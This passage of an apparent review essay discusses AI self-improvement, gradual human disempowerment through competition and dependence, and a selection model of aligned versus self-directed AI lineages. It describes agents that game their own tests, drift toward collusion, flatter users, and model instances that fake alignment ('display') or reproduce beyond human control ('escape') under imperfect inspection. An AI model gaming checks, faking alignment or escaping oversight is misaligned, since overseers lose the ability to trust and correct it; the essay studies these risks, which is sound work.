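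In the first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems with or without a coding tool. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that can solve an easy problem unaided therefore scores higher without the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers gave agents up to five easy problems and then tested them on hard ones.

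They used GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. The first version had no extra training. The second was trained to use the tool from pairs of good and bad answers (DPO), and the third from rewards for its own attempts (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before → after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
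| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Both specially trained versions started out more accurate than the ordinary one and ended up less accurate. Accuracy moved up and down along the way, so small differences don't mean much. The DPO version, for example, scored 43.3% after two easy problems and 52.2% after three. The fall in tool use is much clearer. But the researchers call this a loss of alignment, which is a stretch, because the agents learned a sensible habit from easy problems and applied it where it didn't work.

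The second experiment, on collusion, is closer to what people fear. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, and then saw what everyone had done. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Training against collusion reduced it at first, from 76.8% of untrained agents to 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. But over three rounds, collusion rose in all three groups. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

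The payoffs help explain this. An agent gains on average by colluding if it is more likely than not that at least three of the other seven will join in. If the others decide independently, each must collude with a probability of about 36% for this to hold. The GRPO agents started at almost exactly that probability, so a lucky first round could easily push them above it. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts tended to fail and collusion declined, often to nearly zero.

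A third experiment was more encouraging. Groups of agents bargained over a number that some were assigned to raise and others to lower. Ordinary Qwen agents increasingly acted against their assigned side as the rounds went on, but those trained with DPO rarely did. Training can therefore remain effective in some settings, though Han and colleagues conclude that it offers only limited protection.

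None of these agents designed a successor. Their weights never changed, so an operator could undo the damage by clearing the history. The problem would be harder to fix if an agent passed its notes to the next version, or if a developer trained the next model on them. F-1 gives F-2 the memories of all the earlier machines, and Campbell assumes that everything in them is worth keeping.

### Who builds the next model

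Harris calls AI's role in designing the next generation of AI "substantial and increasing". By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of their research.

AI can write a large share of a new model's code without speeding up the model's development by the same proportion. Suppose a new model takes twelve months, with six for planning and programming and six for running experiments, training and testing. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the total falls to 6.6 months, rather than the 1.2 months it would take if both halves sped up that much. To shorten development much further, AI also has to speed up the computing. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write and revise programs, had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by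 1%.

It is also unclear how long self-improvement can continue without outside help. In their review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recall von Neumann's idea that machines below a threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. They compare this to self-improving AI and find that most systems soon stop improving. Models often misjudge their own work without an outside check, and training on their own output can make each generation less varied than the last. Some of the self-correction experiments date from 2023, so they are a weak guide to what newer models can do. The need for outside checks is better supported, since even the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on human-made benchmarks.

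The agents also could not change its rule for choosing parents. Newer systems relax part of this separation. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. An agent that could also change its own test could easily get a perfect score, as the deleted markers showed.

Wright and Campbell foresaw that machines would help design better machines, and Campbell foresaw that each new one could start with everything its predecessors knew. They mostly left out the time and expense. F-1 makes parts out of air, and F-2 builds its power plant in less than a day. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks and expensive language-model use to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, and it changed only the code around a finished model. If each agent had needed a three-month training run, 80 successive runs would have taken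 20 years. A company must also pay for the processors and electricity, and its investors and managers can refuse to spend the money.

Because real successors require money and hardware, people have some control over them that they lack in the stories. Nobody asks Roal to approve F-2 or the spheres, and the makers in *The Machine* set the task once and then have to accept the results. Today, people at AI companies decide which models to train further, release or retire. They have less control over an automated search, where they may choose only the test and the budget. A successor that cheats on the test can become the parent of several more before anybody reads its code.

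## Gradual displacement through dependence and competition

In some scenarios, investors and managers could refuse to pay for the next AI model but never want to, because each new machine is useful. People adopt the machines willingly, and no machine attacks them. After enough of these choices, people can no longer manage without the machines or compete with them.

### The Book of the Machines

The narrator of Butler's *Erewhon* visits a remote country where complicated machines survive only in museums. Centuries earlier, a treatise against machines had started a civil war that killed about half the population. The winners destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after years of arguing over whether to keep a washerwoman's mangle. The treatise, which Butler developed from his 1863 letter, fills three chapters of the novel.

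"The Book of the Machines", in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, warns about the speed at which machines are changing, not about any existing machine. It answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by pointing out that red clover can't either without the bumblebee, and argues that people help steam engines reproduce in the same way. A steam engine doesn't have to build another one itself, because specialised machines make each of the parts.

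People are therefore the breeders of machines, but competition limits their control. A manufacturer who buys a better engine prospers, while one who keeps the old engine falls behind. Machines can't struggle with each other for survival, so their owners do it for them by competing for business. The treatise compares human choice to that of a train driver, who can stop whenever he pleases, but "can only please to do so at certain points".

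Dependence then makes it hard to go back. According to the treatise, people stripped of all machines, and of the knowledge to make them, would be extinct in six weeks. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so suddenly losing it would be like doubling the population without adding food. The author therefore wants people to give up only the machines they can spare, and to do it soon, because giving them up will do more harm the longer they wait. He expects no clash with the machines, since most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing.

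Only one writer in Erewhon seriously tries to answer him, arguing that machines are extra limbs. In this view, an umbrella is a detachable organ for keeping dry, and a notebook holds part of its owner's memory. But this writer also worries that if machines make the weak equal to the strong, weakness will no longer count against anyone, and the human body may waste away over the generations. Such inherited change is slow, and 271 years is only about ten human generations. A skill can disappear much faster, because a generation that never practises it can't teach it to the next.

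### The Machine Stops

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, is content there. Her son Kuno has been to the surface and seen people living there, and she thinks he is mad.

The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. A popular lecturer warns against first-hand ideas and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them and understands less of the others' duties the better they know their own.

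When the Machine begins to fail, the first faults are small. Sighing noises spoil the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to act shortly, but they get used to each fault and stop complaining. Anyone judging the Machine by the number of complaints would wrongly conclude that it was recovering.

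One night the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Faults in a repair system can compound. Suppose a system develops 1,000 faults a day and its repair machines can fix 1,100, enough to recover from an occasional bad day. If faults in the repair machines cut their capacity to 900, the backlog grows by 100 a day. Some of the new faults will be in the repair machines too, reducing their capacity further.

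Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, though it is in France. Communications then stop without warning, and the air and light fail soon after. Vashti and Kuno die in the wreckage, but Kuno believes that the people on the surface will carry on.

Butler's manufacturers are trapped by their competitors, but Forster's story has only one Machine, so selection among rival machines can't explain its hold on people. Its listeners are trapped because they have no alternative. A rival might even have saved Vashti, since she could have moved to it when the music went wrong.

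### Skill and delegation since 2025

Recent research suggests that people can lose skills within months of starting to use AI. A 2025 study looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

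In early 2026, Anthropic published a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them, half of whom could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do much better than those who just had it write the code. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show how long the gap lasts.

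People are also handing over more of their work to AI. Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its model Claude found that the share in which users delegated a whole task, with little discussion, rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months ending in August 2025. One obvious reason is that models have become more capable. Delegation isn't harmful in itself, and a user who checks the result may lose nothing.

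A later Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations looked for cases where the AI might weaken people's judgment. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about one in 6,000 had a severe potential to lead users into actions that didn't reflect their values. These rates are low, but they add up to many people when a service handles millions of conversations a day. More worryingly, users rated such conversations more favourably than others. A developer who used those ratings as a proxy would be training the model to undermine its users' judgment, even if nobody wanted that.

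These cases are still far from the dependence in Forster's story, because the doctors can practise without the AI and the programmers can read the manual. But if a hospital stopped training people to work unaided, it would have nobody who could take over if the AI failed.

### Bostrom's two futures

Butler and Forster describe people who become weaker. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom considers a future in which intelligence and wealth keep growing while everything people value disappears. He argues against the "Panglossian" belief that past progress gives good grounds for trusting future evolution. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings appeared, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success, so our own record is poor evidence that progress was likely. Even if it was likely, it need not continue.

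His first scenario is the Mindless Outsourcers. Uploads, which are human minds running as software, learn to buy mental functions from one another. An upload that needs arithmetic only when it does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module. Others rent modules for language, and eventually for decisions about their personal lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they are more profitable. More efficient competitors gradually push out the uploads that insist on doing everything themselves.

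The result might be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because no being would be left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He also allows that the scenario may be wrong about efficiency, since the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities much like a human mind.

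In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but have no time for friendship, art, games or love. These things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in the future the fittest life might be constant drudgery, devoted to improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

Bostrom thinks present conditions hide this danger, because people do not try to maximise the number of their descendants. If they did, men would donate as much sperm as they could. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. This depends on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them. An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly. Without limits on copying, the population would soon outgrow any economy, and average income would fall towards subsistence.

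Selection sometimes favours extravagant displays, such as the peacock's tail, which is a costly signal of health. Music or humour might survive in the same way, but Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many such displays serve sexual selection, which uploads wouldn't need, and an auditor could verify someone's abilities using fewer resources than a display would. Costly signals can also be worthless in themselves, like gang violence.

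### Losing without losing anything

A group can be outcompeted by losing its resources to a rival and dying out. In a less familiar sense, it can also be outcompeted while keeping everything it has, if its share of the total shrinks. A calculation makes this second sense clearer.

Suppose one group owns 99% of the world's wealth and another owns 1%. Both earn 5% a year. The smaller group reinvests everything, while the larger spends an amount equal to 3% of its wealth on enjoying life, so its wealth grows by only 2%. The ratio of the larger group's wealth to the smaller's after *t* years is

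99 × (1.02/1.05)^*t*,

which reaches 1 after ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 159 years.

| Year | Larger group's wealth, compared with the start | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 96% |
| 100 | 7.2 times | 85% |
| 159 | 23 times | 50% |
| 200 | 52 times | 23% |
| 300 | 380 times | 1.6% |

The larger group never loses anything and gets richer every year. For the first century it still holds most of the wealth, so its members may see no reason to worry.

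Whether the decline harms them depends on what they need to buy. They can afford far more of anything the economy can keep producing. But the supply of land is fixed, and if its price rises with total wealth, it costs about 23,000 times as much after 300 years. The group, though 380 times richer, can then buy less than 2% of the land it could have bought at the start. Those who already own land can keep it, as long as someone enforces their title. Bostrom calls even the peaceful version a disaster, because the faster-growing group would consume resources that others could have put to better use.

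The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the larger group grew at 4.9% instead of 2%, it would take about 4,800 years to fall to half. A small taste for leisure is therefore much less dangerous than a large one, unless growth becomes much faster.

### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to stop harmful variants from appearing. He rejects this because minds change as they learn and combine, and because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure. The second is to change the conditions so that the lives people value become the fittest. A government could ban outsourcing, but this would be expensive, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their full range of abilities. Most other kinds of agent could remain, since many would be harmless and some useful.

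It might seem that people could protect what they value by spending their own money on it. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Property rights may fail. More productive agents could rob the others, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour.
- Values may drift. If some people who value leisure have descendants who don't, an equal flow in the other direction has to replace them.
- The survival of such lives is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes little difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

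A tax in one country won't solve the problem either. In the example above, once each group holds half the wealth, transferring 1.5% of the faster group's wealth to the slower group each year would keep them level, with both growing at 3.5%. But a neighbouring country that started with the same wealth and grew at 5% would hold nine tenths of the two countries' combined wealth after about 153 years, so selection would act on countries instead of individuals. The taxing country might foresee this and scrap the tax long before it fell behind.

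Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, so it has no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers or even a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. War might produce one anyway. If agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of those who valued things besides efficiency might end up on the winning side, though with great losses and risk.

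He recognises that a singleton could become a permanent global tyranny, and he doesn't say people should start building one now. He also doesn't claim that his two scenarios are the likely outcome. His argument is conditional, and its weakest point is the assumption that the competitive gap will last. Countries with weekends and pensions have often been richer than countries without them, so what people value doesn't always slow growth.

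### A race to settle space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of colonists who send out "seeds" to settle "oases" such as stars. Each oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, because no authority could easily enforce property rights against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

A colony grows for *s* years and then launches *N* seeds. If on average one in *A* survives the journey, it founds *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies. The lineage advances at an average speed of

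*x* / (*s* + δ + *x*/*v*),

where *x* is the distance each seed travels, *v* its speed and δ the time it takes to stop. A lineage with *G* below 1 dies out. One with *G* above 1 could leave earlier with fewer seeds, and its descendants would then pull ahead. So after enough generations, the colonists at the very front are those who travel as fast as possible while only just replacing themselves.

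Suppose the oases are 10 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light and stop instantly, and one seed in 100 survives. Patient colonists wait 100 years, until they can launch 1,000 seeds, and start ten colonies each time. Hasty colonists leave after 60 years with 100 seeds and start only one. Including the 20-year trip, the patient lineage advances 10 light-years every 120 years and the hasty lineage 10 every 80. After 12,000 years, the patient colonists have travelled 1,000 light-years and the hasty ones 1,500, so everyone in the farthest 500 light-years descends from people who always left as soon as they could.

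Hanson found that the model allows for lone systems like ours in large, quiet regions with unused resources, because colonists who fall behind would rather catch up with the front than stay to build anything.

Selection needs many generations to have this effect. *Space races* argues that colonists who travel very long distances in a single step would go through few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. Colonists who care about other things could also imitate the fast ones and enjoy the gains after the race, provided their values survived it. Hanson's later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period, which brings him close to Bostrom's position.

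### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the argument to present institutions. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to keep them running. AI could replace people more cheaply in one role after another, and each institution would then have less reason to serve the people it no longer needed.

Companies pay wages because they need workers. If AI does the work for less, wages fall or disappear, and companies produce for whoever still has money. AI systems may also take over decisions about hiring, investment and purchasing, so people would lose influence over what the economy produces as well as their income.

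Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so an ideology that killed or impoverished its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most books and posts, and talk to people more than their friends do, harmful ideas could spread even if they ruined everyone who believed them. Companies would keep the content that held people's attention, including content that held it by exploiting their weaknesses.

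States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, desert or refuse an order. This gives governments a reason to listen to them even between elections. A state that taxes AI companies, fights with drones and runs its offices with software has less to fear from a strike. Citizens may keep the vote, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

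Each change makes the others easier. People without wages have less money for political campaigns, and if people widely admire efficiency, they may come to see human officials as a source of error. A government that depends on AI companies for revenue is less likely to restrict them.

Gradual displacement can happen without an AI system copying itself. Suppose one insurer replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices. Customers switch to it, and rival insurers either do the same or shrink. The business practice spreads through selection among companies, even if they all rent the same model from the same supplier and the model never changes. Hendrycks also begins with market competition, but he uses it to predict what the AI systems themselves will be like.

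The mechanism doesn't require hostile goals either. It can operate even if the insurer's AI processes every claim exactly as instructed and the company's managers regret every layoff. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. That makes it hard to test for, because a developer who examined each model separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

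### Who owns the machines

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if people own the AI systems, they can lose their jobs and still receive the income. Wages would disappear, but profits would go to the owners of capital, and AI advisers could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader added that shareholders already profit from companies whose work they don't follow or understand.

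The paper's defenders reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. People who live entirely on dividends, unlike workers, couldn't earn a living if they lost their assets. The defenders also doubt that ordinary savers could buy into the right companies, since the law has kept most people from investing in private AI firms. Many people have no savings to invest.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes AI-run corporations that can hold assets. To the objection that this would hasten disempowerment, it replies, "Compared to what?" It argues that the returns from automating work will go somewhere in any case, and it leaves much of the problem of disempowerment to politics. That reply is fair but incomplete, because assets held by such corporations would no longer support Davidson's argument that people own the capital.

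Davidson accepts that a small minority may own almost everything. He thinks this is much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans, because the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have good AI advice, strong reasons to keep control and few rivals to bargain with. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a reasonable criticism of the paper's boldest claim, but people who own nothing would be in much the same position whether a small minority held power or no humans did.

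### Votes and taxes

Citizens could also vote for a share of the income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive. It compares the future with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by saying that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services. Their citizens have had little say in how they are governed, however, which fits the argument better. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the order of events matters and supports the paper's advice to legislate early.

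A ruler can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over the rates or the spending. Critics object that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II fled the country. If people fought their own displacement as hard as kings fought theirs, it would be far more visible than the word "gradual" suggests.

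A country that requires human staff by law may lose business to one that doesn't, which is the difficulty Bostrom saw in local taxes. But Davidson points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they might agree on common rules more easily than a thousand competitors could.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard argument that people will always find work. Even if AI is better at every job, its advantage will be larger in some than in others, and both sides gain if people do the jobs where its advantage is smallest. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from her legal work.

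This argument shows that people could still sell their work, but not that they would earn enough to live on. Suppose an AI system costs $2 an hour to run and translates ten times as fast as a person. A human translator of the same quality could then charge no more than 20 cents an hour. The translator could charge more if processors were scarce. If the same computing time could earn $500 an hour in drug research, using it for translation would mean giving up that income, and the human translator could charge up to $50 an hour.

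Comparative advantage therefore protects wages as long as computing power is scarce relative to its most valuable uses, and AI companies are spending heavily to make it more plentiful. People might still earn more in work where customers want a human, such as live music or childcare. How many people could make a living that way depends on how much extra customers would pay for a human, and on whether those customers have incomes themselves.

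### Whether people would accept it

Losing influence need not be bad for everyone. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, responded to Kulveit that the aristocracy lost power during the industrial revolution and most people did not regret it. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be wise, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Barnett's comparison is less convincing if the winners might not be conscious, because factory owners and workers could enjoy what the aristocrats lost, while nobody enjoys anything in Bostrom's first scenario.

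Davidson also expects people to notice a gradual problem and respond to it, since they would have years to study it and AI systems to help. But in the most plausible version of the scenario he could construct, people don't want to hear about the problem. About twenty companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down the long-term risks, and most customers prefer these systems to truthful ones. The ratings in Anthropic's study are consistent with such a preference, though they come from one company's users and concern a small share of conversations.

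Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out too much of society, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of being replaced could produce strikes, bans or new political movements long before AI could replace everyone. He calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity.

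His criticism applies better to Forster, whose characters mostly pray and wait, than to Butler. Butler's Erewhonians read a book about what machines might become and began a war over existing machines, which the book's author considered harmless. They escaped dependence on machines but lost half their population and nearly three centuries of inventions.

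## Whether machines that need people will treat them well

Butler had taken a more hopeful view of dependence nine years before *Erewhon*, in his letter "Darwin Among the Machines". He published it in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius, and his *Canterbury Pieces* reprints it. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably be better off, because machines would depend on them much as people depend on animals.

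### Butler's argument and his doubts

Butler argued that machines would need people to feed them, repair them, help them reproduce and turn their dead bodies into new machines. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he wrote, a great many people would die too, and machines without people would be "as badly off or even worse". He also thought people would be better off than sheep in one respect, because machines could not eat them.

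Butler then undermines the argument. He says machines will stop depending entirely on people once they develop better "reproductive organs", which he thinks people would gladly supply. He notes that machinery already makes machinery, and jokes that nothing would please the human race more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible has admitted that people are already slaves.

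The argument has another weakness, which Butler doesn't mention. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker one alive and productive, but not necessarily to treat it well. Egg producers depend completely on hens, and many still keep them in cramped cages because that makes the eggs cheaper.

Competition among machines adds a further problem. A carter who feeds his horse well benefits because he gets a stronger horse. But if one line of machines made people healthier, and those people then looked after all machines equally well, less helpful machines would get the same care without having done as much to earn it.

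### Lo and Zhao's model

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026), uses a mathematical model to find out when Butler's argument works. Its basic unit is the instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more instances. The labels describe only what an instance does, not its motives.

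All instances in a lineage inherit the same probability, *f*, of acting in the aligned way, so in a large lineage *f* is also the share of instances that are aligned. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year.

Instances in a lineage share weights, hardware and suppliers, so a shock such as a flaw in the weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown can occasionally disable the whole lineage at once. The instances can't reproduce again until they are restored, and people may restore aligned instances more readily than self-directed ones. Alignment therefore works like insurance, because it slows the lineage's growth somewhat in most generations but protects it when a shock hits.

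To see which lineage wins, multiply its growth factors over many generations. A lineage that doubles four times and then shrinks to a tenth has an average growth factor of 1.62, but after all five generations it is only 1.6 times its original size. Averages are misleading here because one very bad generation reduces everything that comes after it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and over a long run the growth per generation settles down:

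(1/*t*) log(N_t/N_0) → *p* log(growth in a shock) + (1 − *p*) log(growth in a normal generation),

where N_t is the lineage's size after *t* generations and *p* the chance of a shock. The right-hand side is the expected log growth. A lineage with a higher value will eventually outnumber one with a lower value by any factor, so selection favours whatever *f* makes it largest. No machine has to work this out or care about the result.

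### A worked illustration

The following numbers are for illustration only and do not come from Lo and Zhao. Suppose a generation is normal 80% of the time, and a lineage then grows by a factor of 2 − 0.5*f*. In the other 20% there is a shock, and the factor is 0.1 + 0.7*f*. Expected log growth is

0.8 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.2 ln(0.1 + 0.7*f*).

It peaks where 0.4/(2 − 0.5*f*) = 0.14/(0.1 + 0.7*f*), which gives *f* = 0.24/0.35, or about 0.69. The table compares this lineage with two purer ones.

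| Aligned share | Normal growth | Shock growth | Size after 5 generations, 1 with a shock | Size after 50 generations, 10 with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.6 times | 110 times |
| 0.69 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 4.4 times | 2.6 million times |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 4.1 times | 1.2 million times |

The wholly self-directed lineage is ahead until the first shock. The mixed lineage does better than the fully aligned one because the last third of the protection against shocks loses more in normal generations than it saves in shocks.

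Suppose people become so prosperous, thanks to the aligned instances, that they restore every instance equally well. Growth in a shock is then 0.8 for every lineage. Growth in a normal generation is still 2 − 0.5*f*, so the best *f* is 0. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that if people restore and reward both kinds of instance equally, selection favours no alignment at all, however much good the aligned ones do. Machines as a whole might gain from looking after people, but each lineage does better by leaving that work to the others.

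### When machines can restore themselves

The illustration can also represent Butler's worry about reproductive organs. Suppose self-directed instances learn to restore themselves, so that growth in a shock becomes 0.6 + 0.2*f*. An aligned instance still does better in a shock, at 0.8 compared with 0.6, but the difference no longer makes up for what it loses in normal times, and the best *f* drops from 0.69 to 0.

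Lo and Zhao assume instead that self-restoration helps both kinds of instance equally. If it adds 0.5 to each, growth in a shock is 0.6 + 0.7*f* and the best *f* is 0.11. If it adds 0.6 or more, the best *f* is 0. Their general formula, for a world in which people offer restoration but no other reward, is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1),

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. Here *c* is the share of normal growth that an aligned instance gives up. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Human restoration is worth *h* and self-restoration *a*. The first term is the value of the insurance, the second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed instances anyway, and the third subtracts for self-restoration.

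The illustration assumes frequent shocks, which favour alignment. With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost, the first term caps the aligned share at 20% even if people never make a mistake. If machines can't restore themselves at all, people still have to direct their help correctly more than about 86% of the time for selection to favour any alignment. Once self-restoration is worth about a fifth as much as human restoration, selection favours no alignment, however accurate people are.

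Machines can also outgrow human help by becoming more numerous, without getting any better at restoring themselves. In the same illustration, if self-restoration is worth 0.3 to every instance, the best aligned share is 34%. If the number of instances then doubles while the total amount of human help stays fixed, each instance gets half as much help, and the best aligned share falls to zero.

A simpler way to favour alignment is to reward it in normal times. If people reward aligned instances enough to make up for what they lose by serving them, those instances do at least as well as self-directed ones in normal generations and better in shocks, so selection favours full alignment.

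### Whether people would keep checking

Somebody has to find out which machines behave well and direct help to them. This takes money and effort, but everyone may benefit from better-behaved machines, including people who did none of the checking. If so, directing help this way is a public good, like the way of life that Bostrom thought people would fail to pay for.

In the model, people inherit a tendency to check or not to check, and checking leaves them with fewer descendants. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the checkers die out and alignment then disappears. If the checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, the result can depend on how many of them start out. A few checkers affect the machines too little to benefit from checking. Above a critical number, checkers gain more than they lose, and checking can spread to the whole population.

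The free-rider problem is real, but heredity is an odd way to model it, because people change their habits within a few years. A government can also tax everybody to pay for AI inspectors, as it does for food inspectors. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result.

People also need enough skill to manage without AI while they restrict it. Lo and Zhao treat this skill as another kind of insurance, since it lowers human reproduction and helps only when AI fails. If it lowers reproduction by 30% and a serious AI failure occurs in 10% of human generations, selection favours keeping a third of people independent. If failures occur in only 3% of generations, the share falls to a tenth. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people able to control it, much as in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

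### Enough alignment to survive

Selection can favour some alignment, but less than people need. In the model, aligned instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones make it shrink. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If an aligned instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and the effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share above one third. The 20% in the earlier example would be too low.

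What happens next depends on whether AI can grow without people. If it can, and it grows faster than the human population does, human numbers fall towards zero. If machines can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population can do less to restore them, so each shock cuts the number of machines more deeply and they do less harm. Human numbers then never fall to zero. This part of Butler's argument holds up best, and it doesn't require machines to be kind, although it protects the species and not any particular person.

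Between these cases, luck can matter a great deal. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with machines that could partly restore themselves. In 52% of them, alignment passed the level people needed within ten human generations. In one run, AI suffered five shocks during the first human generation and people flourished, while in another it suffered only one and the human population declined towards zero. The early shocks held back the growth of AI and gave people time to become more numerous and more useful to it.

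### Penalties

Besides offering rewards, people can at present refuse to deploy an AI model or to give it computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty on reproduction. They compare four types of instance. The self-directed type ignores people's wishes, and the compliant type actually performs the service. The display type spends resources on looking aligned without being so, and the escape type spends them on reproducing where people can't control it.

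In their example, compliance reduces normal growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of that of an unpenalised self-directed instance.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

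Compliance is the most successful type only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-direction does best. Above it, display does best, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake but never punish those that put on a good show. As with antibiotics and bacteria, severe but imperfect control favours the variants that can evade it.

Better inspection would help more than fine-tuning the penalty. If inspectors misjudged one instance in twenty, compliance would beat the other three types at any penalty above about 11%, including a total ban on reproduction. But the example assumes that display always works and takes the same effort however good the inspectors are, and neither is likely.

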